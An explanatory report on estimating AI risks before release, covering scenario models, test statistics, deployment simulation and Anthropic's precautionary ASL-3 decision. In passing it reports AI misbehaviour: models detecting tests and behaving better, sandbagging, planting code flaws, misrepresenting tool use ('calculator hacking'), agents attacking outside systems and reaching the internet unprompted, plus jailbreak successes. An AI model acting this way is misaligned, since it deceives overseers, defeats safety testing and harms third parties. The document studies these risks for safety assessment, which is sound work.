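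Karnofsky proposes that companies release their risk management early, which differs from the argument companies make for releasing models first and studying them later. OpenAI calls its version of that argument "iterative deployment". By Karnofsky's reasoning, a rough estimate that a company publishes with its gaps marked, and revises every few months, seems like a good first version. He gives a strong reason to act before rigorous numbers are available, but a much weaker reason to publish no numbers at all. He does warn that premature pressure, even to follow voluntary standards, could be misguided and obstruct progress.

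A rough number can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when someone uses them to compare very different risks. Loss of control has no historical record to draw on, and harms such as discrimination may not fit a numerical scale. Collman and colleagues would answer that it is good practice for an assessor who knows little to report a very wide range. That avoids false precision in the report, but a range from negligible to intolerable doesn't help a board that has to make a yes-or-no decision.

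A better argument for deferral is that use reveals risks that testing misses. Testers regularly fail to find weaknesses before release, according to Ziosi and colleagues, who cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Other harms build up too slowly for a short test to catch. In the recorded conversations of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over months and across many separate chats, a pattern that no evaluation of single exchanges would have measured.

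The example also shows how deferring an estimate can be dangerous, since the evidence came to light through a death. A company learns from use only if it monitors that use, and Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary and fragmented, with usage data often limited to high-level statistics. A developer that defers its estimate because real use will be more informative should be able to say what data it will collect and who will study it.

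Delay also has drawbacks. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that careful companies need a lead over their rivals to take expensive precautions. If they paused now, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. However, Decker is arguing against companies pausing alone, and a legal requirement would also bind their domestic competitors. It would not bind foreign ones, so part of his objection still applies. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out, the public would also keep the models it already has, and would only temporarily lose the extra benefit of the next one.

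### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates without letting an inaccurate one decide whether a model is released. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but nobody can yet reliably check whether a model stays within one. Testers can check capability thresholds much more easily, but a developer that picks one by intuition does not know how much risk it is allowing.

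They therefore recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds. The company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a limit on risk, such as the largest acceptable increase in the probability of a biological attack. Analysts then map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test their models against it.

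Requiring risk estimates could make the rules looser as well as stricter. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies had mostly asked whether a model's ability could lead to a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. A threshold chosen that way may be too strict if, say, few people have both the skill and the wish to exploit the ability. Estimating all risks in the same units also shows whether a company tolerates far more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens.

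For now, they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might also estimate the risk of a release directly, but an estimate above the limit would not automatically block the release. It might instead require managers to notify the board or the regulator, or to commission further tests from outsiders. Risk estimates should carry more weight as they become more reliable.

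One objection is that an estimate too poor to decide a release is also too poor to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues partly concede this and advise companies to weigh expert judgement and principles of safe design as well. But timing makes a difference, because a company sets its thresholds before a particular model's revenue depends on them, and critics have months to dispute the reasoning.

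The Koessler proposal and Russell's differ clearly when a risk estimate is vague. Suppose a regulator's limit is a one in 1,000 chance of some disaster per year, and the developer's estimate ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 100 (these figures are invented). Under Russell's burden of proof, the developer may not release the model, because it hasn't shown that the risk is below the limit. Under the Koessler proposal, the result goes to the board, which may approve the release. The proposals disagree about who should bear the consequences when the risk is uncertain, and better estimates would only make such cases rarer.

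The proposal's weak point is that it has no test for when estimates are reliable enough to base decisions on. Murray and colleagues don't yet trust even their own exact cybercrime figures for that purpose. Without a test, companies could keep risk estimates in an advisory role indefinitely. A regulator could fairly ask companies to record predictions, such as next year's losses from a given kind of fraud, and compare them with the actual results, though this would work only for common crimes and not for rare catastrophes.

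### Open weights, revocable access and internal use

How much can wait depends largely on whether the developer can take the model back, and on whether taking it back would help.

**Open weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards. Russell stresses this in ERR's *TI pioneer* and says the only remaining remedy would be a lock built into the chips. A realistic risk estimate therefore has to leave the safeguards out. For the invoice fraud described earlier, the developer would have to count the full $25 million a year that the model adds, not the $5 million left after refusals and account closures.

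When a developer cannot withdraw a model after release, pressure to keep it on sale hardly matters. Real use still produces evidence, but the developer can apply it only to the next model, so there is little reason to defer an estimate of severe harm. The best argument for deferring it is that an equally capable model is already available, so the new one adds almost no risk. But that is itself an estimate, and the developer can make it before release by naming the other model and comparing the two. The developer should not count models that it only expects rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company did so, each could behave recklessly on the ground that the others would.

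**Revocable access.** When users reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can shut it off. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline this way in 2026. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the models three days after release because it was alarmed by their performance at cyberattacks in testing, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Withdrawal was possible, but it took a government order, and the worrying evidence came from tests that the company could have weighed before release.

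Deferring a risk estimate until after deployment is most defensible for harms that grow gradually and can be detected. A developer doesn't need to know whether its model will add $10 million or $40 million a year to invoice fraud, provided it monitors for fraud and has said beforehand what level would make it restrict access. It can then correct a mistake while the losses are still tolerable. If a model helps people make a pathogen, one success may be enough to cause intolerable harm, and shutting off the model afterwards would not undo it. The developer should estimate that risk before release, even if it can only give a wide range.

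Commercial pressure is also strongest at this point, because the company loses revenue every day the model is off. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks when it found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, but later released Astra even though its testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. In 2025 OpenAI had also reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. An exception like that makes a promise to withdraw a model less reliable, so someone outside the company should be able to enforce the promise.

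A model that only its developer's staff can use seems easiest to withdraw, and the staff can log everything it does. The developer can reasonably wait until it plans a release to estimate public misuse, and internal use may improve those estimates.

Risks from the model itself, however, can arise without a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that systems from several laboratories have attacked third parties. The AI Security Institute also accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. In 2025 Collman and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for treating automated AI research mainly as something outsiders might misuse, when the company's own use could be the greater danger.

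Outsiders also know least about internal deployment. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is public about how companies decide on it, and cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure. An unstated risk level is especially hard to criticise when outsiders don't know that the company has made a deployment decision.

Demanding a precise figure would be unrealistic because evidence is scarce this early. But before giving a model network access or control of important machines, a developer can roughly estimate how likely it is to damage outside systems. The developer can postpone that estimate only by withholding the access, and even then it has to consider how well the isolation works. In a September essay, Amodei cited cybersecurity tests in which models reportedly reached the internet on their own, according to LBC.

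## How risk is estimated before deployment and where testing stops

A developer can estimate a risk before release by building a scenario model, like the step-by-step calculation for invoice fraud. It can also test the AI model many times and calculate how often it might still fail. Scenario models suit harms that need an attacker and a chain of events, but many of their inputs are opinions. Testing produces measurements, but the failure rates that matter for a product used hundreds of millions of times a day are far too low for testing to measure.

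### A worked scenario model

The nine cyberattack scenarios by Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues are among the most detailed published attempts to estimate risk. The scenario they document most fully uses real figures, unlike the invoice fraud example, whose figures were invented. In it, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public website, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

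They began with a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, and gave each step a probability based on crime reports and security surveys, which an outside expert then reviewed. For example, they put the chance that the gang can spread from the first machine through the network at 65%, with a range of 50% to 80%. They put the chance that the encryption does its damage at 80%, partly because one source reported that 58% of backups fail during recovery. All the steps multiplied together give 6.4%. With ten such gangs, 200 attacks per gang per year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is:

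10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They also checked whether these figures were plausible. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. A published estimate of the total for 2024 was $813 million.

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues used tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid people to find. For each factor, they asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. Some of the links between tasks and factors are weak. As with phishing, they had no test of ransom negotiation, so they estimated the AI's effect on it from Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the gang would encrypt the files.

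### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No data connects a score on a hacking puzzle to the success rate of real attackers, so someone has to estimate how the two are related. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and gave a second set of answers. One scenario required 50 such judgements from each expert.

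This is called expert elicitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, and the AI experts had nothing comparable. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

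A controlled human study would be better evidence. Researchers could give one group an AI model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how many people in each group complete a step. Murray and colleagues would prefer such studies where possible, but the studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state's top spies attacking a weapons manufacturer. The studies also cover only models that already exist. As AI spreads into ordinary work, it becomes harder to find out how people perform without it.

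Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues consulted them on only one scenario and had a language model simulate five different experts for all nine. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

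### Carrying the uncertainty through

Murray and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate a spread of possible losses. They fitted a curve to each expert's range, then drew a random value for every factor and multiplied the values, repeating the draw and multiplication 100,000 times. Multiplying the best guesses would have given a single number without showing how uncertain it was. They drew all the values in each round from the same expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about one step stayed pessimistic about the others.

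For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a yearly loss between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of results. The most likely value was about $103 million, almost the same as without AI. A board that saw only that number might conclude that AI had made no difference. For an AI able to solve the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks, the range was higher, from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

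Even a 200-fold range can be too narrow. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 76% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6.4% of the time. A modest increase to 84% per step raises that to 17%. An AI model that is better at one step of an attack is usually better at the others too, so estimates that are too low for one step tend to be too low for the rest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume their factors are independent and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the connections is laborious, because even ten factors have 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking for the probability of each step given success in the previous one.

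How uncertainty is handled can reverse a result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the risk appeared to fall when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average.

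When evidence is this thin, a coarser method may be more suitable. Murray and colleagues summarise one such method, the probabilistic risk assessment for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025). It places each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, then combines them into one of ten risk levels. The likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the AI has the ability, that someone misuses it if so, and that the misuse causes harm. Bands that span a factor of ten or more don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. But two quite different models can fall in the same band, so the method is less useful for deciding whether a new safeguard is worth adding.

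### What a scenario model can support

Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that many of these methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only the scenarios somebody chose to model. A safety case therefore can't rely on a low estimate to show that the total risk is below a limit, since the missing scenarios could contain most of the risk, although a high estimate is still a reason to hold a model back.

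Comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates. Two risk models might give estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold, yet both show that blocking one step of an attack would help more than blocking another. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and looking at where the results agree.

Nobody has shown that any of these risk models predicts actual harm. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes these models cover have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources disagree widely about losses, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether an attacker used AI. Simulated experts add another difficulty because the developer would be using a language model to estimate the danger of language models. For now, a developer can vary each input and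 see how much the estimate changes, which shows where an error would matter most but can't show that the estimate is right.

### The limit of clean tests

A developer that tests a finished model doesn't have to ask for opinions. Suppose the model has a fixed, unknown probability p of failing on each use, and the developer runs n independent tests without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

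(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million. A product that fails once in a million uses would still fail 100 times a day if it were used 100 million times a day.

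| Clean tests | Failure rate shown, with 95% confidence | Failures the tests can't rule out at 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Below 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 a day |
| 1 million | Below 3 in a million | 300 a day |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 100 a day |
| 300 million | Below 1 in 100 million | 1 a day |
| 110 billion | Below 1 in 36.5 billion | 1 a year |

The last row requires testing equivalent to three years of full public use, with no failures, before release. In general, a developer that wants to rule out more than one expected failure over some period needs to test three times that period's use without a failure. A hundred rude answers or wrong sums a day may be tolerable, but one set of usable instructions for a pathogen a year may not be.

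The true rate may be far lower than the bound. A model that fails once in ten million uses will usually pass all three million tests, so the tests usually can't distinguish it from a model that never fails.

Even this modest result depends on assumptions that AI testing often breaks:

- The tests must be independent. If a developer writes 3,000 prompts and has software rephrase each one a thousand times, it has three million tests on paper. If the rephrasings of a prompt all succeed or fail together, it really has 3,000, and the bound is one in 1,000.
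- The tests must resemble real use. This fails most badly for misuse, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. They search for the ones that work and share them, so a flaw that affects one prompt in a billion can account for most of what attackers do a week after someone finds it.
- The developer must notice failures. If its grading software catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
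- The system must stay the same. New tools, new instructions or further training can change the failure rate, and the old tests then describe a system that nobody is using.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer. If so, even a large number of clean tests would be misleading.

### What flight software taught engineers

Software engineers met this limit of testing long before AI companies did. The US aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, which Koessler and colleagues cite as an example of a numerical risk threshold. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies of the system running continuously.

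Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA drew the general conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined the obvious alternative of having separate teams write several versions of the program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. To prove that the versions fail independently, engineers would need to do as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

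AI developers make a similar calculation when they stack safeguards. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is one in a million. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter misses a tenth of the dangerous answers the model gives, the true rate is one in 10,000.

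Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Butler and Finelli had asked what testing alone could prove, but this method let Littlewood and Strigini also consider other evidence, such as experience with earlier products. They found that it couldn't add enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

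They also showed that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely, the chance that a system with n failure-free uses will get through another m without failing is roughly n/(n + m). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of getting through another year. A model with three million clean tests has about a 3% chance of getting through its first day of 100 million uses without a failure. Treating all rates as equally likely is pessimistic, and a developer with good reasons to expect a low rate could fairly object to it, but would have to state those reasons.

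Aviation regulators kept their limit anyway, and they rely heavily on evidence of how engineers design and check the software. AI developers have less evidence of this kind because nobody designs a model's behaviour line by line.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later worked on conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use such reasons without overstating them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete starting belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer has. The conservative method needs only a partial belief and fills in the rest with the least favourable assumptions.

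Suppose a developer's engineers are 90% confident, because of the safeguards they built, that a failure occurs at most once in ten million uses. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in a million. The least favourable assumption is that if the engineers are right, the rate is exactly one in ten million, and if they are wrong, it is only just above one in a million, where testing has the most trouble detecting it. After n clean tests, the confidence that the engineers are right is:

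0.9 × e^(−n/10,000,000) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/1,000,000)]

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean tests, compared with three million under the rule of three.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the engineers' 90% confidence. If they were only 50% confident, the developer would need about 3.3 million clean tests, slightly more than with no prior belief. And if their 90% confidence applied only to the one-in-a-million rate, no amount of clean testing would be guaranteed to raise it, because in the worst case the true rate is just above or just below that rate. The method is useful in a safety case because the developer has to write down the belief on which the conclusion depends. A reviewer can then ask what justifies the 90%, though for an AI model the answer will often be expert judgement again.

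### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Testers can also get around the rule of three by getting more information from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to get a harmful answer, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A language model gives varying answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 500 attempts. Even when no test produces a harmful answer, these probabilities differ between prompts, and the highest ones show which prompts are most likely to produce the first harmful answers.

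They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If a prompt has elicitation probability p, they give it the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds follows roughly a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in its test set, then extends the line to a much larger n. From 1,000 test prompts, it can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be. Hydrologists use the same family of curves to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

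Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger, which gives the developer false confidence, in about a third of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

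The forecasts also show how small probabilities add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

However, Jones and colleagues checked these forecasts only against larger sets of computer-written prompts, not against real use. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets and came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although many different answers could do the same harm. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of prompts. It may, but such a forecast would rest on ten data points and the assumption that future users will make similar requests.

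### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has checked its forecasts of model misbehaviour against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the old model's last reply, and had the new model write that reply instead. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. The misbehaviour rate in these replies was the forecast. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way.

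OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, its typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The strictest test was GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Where they could, they also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

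The method did less well against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The method was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall, so much of its apparent accuracy on GPT-5.4 reflects how similar that model was to its predecessor. It was more useful for the cases developers most need to know about, beating the baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the model's behavior had changed.

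The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. At 100 million replies a day, the predicted rate would give 1,700 cases daily and the observed rate about 35,000. The researchers trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and calculate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

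The same grader produced both the forecasts and the later rates. If it missed some kind of deception before release, it probably missed it afterwards too, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

The researchers have since extended the method to the coding agents that OpenAI staff use. They replayed 120,000 sessions, with a second model simulating the tools, to estimate how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of chats, but less accurately. The average error was 2.44-fold with one such collection, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data.

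None of this helps with very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which at 100 million messages a day could still mean 500 cases daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Red teaming and targeted testing may still find it, because they involve searching for it deliberately, but they don't show how often it will occur.

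### What a staged release can show

If tests can't reproduce real use, a developer can release the model to a small group first and monitor it for failures. If 10,000 people each use it ten times a day for a month, they produce three million uses, and a month without failures shows a failure rate below about one in a million. The arithmetic is the same as for laboratory tests, but the prompts come from people doing real tasks.

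A trial of this size is very good at finding common problems. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would probably appear about 30 times. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses would have only a 26% chance of appearing in the trial. After full release, at 100 million uses a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Jones and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on small trials.

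Expanding gradually doesn't remove the gap. Suppose a developer completes a stage of n uses without a failure and then makes the next stage ten times larger. The first stage showed a failure rate below 3/n, so the evidence is compatible with up to 30 failures in the next 10n uses, whatever the size of n. Staged release works when the developer can tolerate those 30 failures, notice them and stop, as it probably can with invoice fraud.

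A limited release can also improve a scenario model, because the developer can measure how often people attempt a dangerous request, how often the refusals hold and how quickly it closes an abuser's account. These measurements of early steps in the chain replace some of the experts' guesses. Jones and colleagues suggest also monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment, since it may rise before any harmful answer appears. If the early steps become more common, the developer has a reason to stop expanding the release before anyone completes the last step.

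For a rare catastrophe, the trial may contain no relevant tests. If one user in ten million wants to make a pathogen, a group of 10,000 has about a one-in-1,000 chance of including such a person, and a smaller chance if the developer chose people it trusts. Without such a person, the three million clean uses would provide almost no evidence of how the model would respond to one. Even if the trial included one, making and releasing a pathogen could take many months, so the developer could record a clean month while the attack was under way.

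## Risks that cannot yet be measured

Developers often release a model without measurements of some of its risks. These measurements are missing for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

A developer may simply not have measured a risk yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company did not run its own chemical weapons tests because it had prioritized biological weapons. The company relied instead on chemical risk analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. More money and staff would make such tests possible, so a developer that does not run them should explain why.

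For other risks, nobody has a valid test. Researchers can measure whether an AI-written essay changes readers' minds about a policy, but that reveals little about what a highly persuasive model could do to millions of people over months of conversation. Running the essay test more often wouldn't help, because somebody first has to work out what to test.

A model may also invalidate an otherwise valid test by detecting it. Testers might give a model access to company code to see whether it plants a flaw. If the model detects that the situation is staged, it may behave well only for that reason, and the test result will not distinguish it from a model that would never plant a flaw. The developer then needs safeguards that would work even if the test result were wrong.

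Finally, there are dangers nobody on the project has thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

A risk can move between these situations, and better models can make it harder to measure. While models failed simple biology tests, a developer could argue that they posed little danger. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, which ruled out that argument but wasn't strong evidence of danger. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies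 take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

### What the frameworks require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, which it is now revising. Under Measure 1.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations start by measuring the most significant risks and properly document those they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 3.2, they consider, but do not have to adopt, ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques or have no metrics yet. Manage 2.3 covers procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once somebody identifies it.

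NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low. A missing estimate in the documentation therefore shouldn't be read as zero risk. NIST also wants organisations to demonstrate before deployment that the residual risk is within their tolerance, but the guide doesn't explain how to do this for a risk they have recorded as unmeasurable.

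OpenAI tracks an AI ability only if the risk it creates can be measured. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this as one of five criteria. The risk must also be plausible, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas met the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it.

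OpenAI put other abilities into "Research Categories", which its *Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for them, but no test result in these areas triggers a safeguard. The list included nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, models that undermine safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

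Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) treated persuasion similarly, in the footnote that Collman and colleagues criticised. It also listed sophisticated cyberattacks among the abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but set no level of ability that would trigger them. Anthropic planned to set one later, once it understood the risk better.

### Whether a commitment needs a test

Collman and colleagues object that rules like these concentrate on dangers the companies already understand. A danger is often hard to measure because it is new or because the model can interfere with the measurement, and both are reasons to worry about it more. OpenAI, for example, places sandbagging among its research categories. But if a model can deliberately fail a hacking test, the result for a tracked category depends on an ability that the company doesn't yet track.

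Companies can reply that an if-then commitment is empty unless people can check whether its condition has been met. If Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any "dangerously persuasive" model, nobody could have said when the promise applied, and the company could have declared every model safe. A company also has a limited number of good testers, and it may save more lives by having them study pathogen risks thoroughly than by spreading them across every risk.

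This is a good reason not to set a precise threshold for persuasion, but developers should still include persuasion among the risks they address. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework while still working on how to measure it. Collman and colleagues describe another solution, used in the petroleum industry. Once a company has formally documented a risk, it needs either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit decision to accept it, neither of which requires a test. An AI company could similarly name an executive who accepts the persuasion risk of each release and publish the reasons.

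Tying safeguards only to measurable abilities can also leave gaps. The critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that, under the 2025 version, only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). A model could presumably be misaligned without being an exceptional hacker, in which case nothing would have triggered those safeguards.

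### The precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4

For risks that did have a capability threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy included precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed the threshold because tests can't rule that out.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all its models ran under the second level, ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below this threshold. It promised that if it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

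The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections not to need them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next, most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready in time and expected the first version to have faults that only practice would reveal.

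The main evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The "uplift" is a model group's score divided by the internet-only group's score. In two further tests, the models worked alone on long virology tasks that involved designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols.

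| Test | Low enough to reassure | High enough to alarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the human trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

The human trial alone put Opus 4 within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was sensible because the groups were small, and each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points. If the true scores had been 20% and 65%, both well within those margins, the uplift would have been 3.25 times.

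Anthropic could have come away from the trial reassured or unsure, but the trial also couldn't have shown that the model was dangerous. Since the internet group scored 25%, even a perfect score by the Opus 4 group would have been only a fourfold uplift, and Anthropic had set fivefold as the alarming level.

The rest of the evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But every participant's plan contained critical failures, and the Deloitte specialists found that the model still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

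Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, although both its virology scores fell in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. Anthropic's reasons included the low uplift and Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. Still, the comparison shows that "we can't rule it out" was a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and another executive could have reached a different one.

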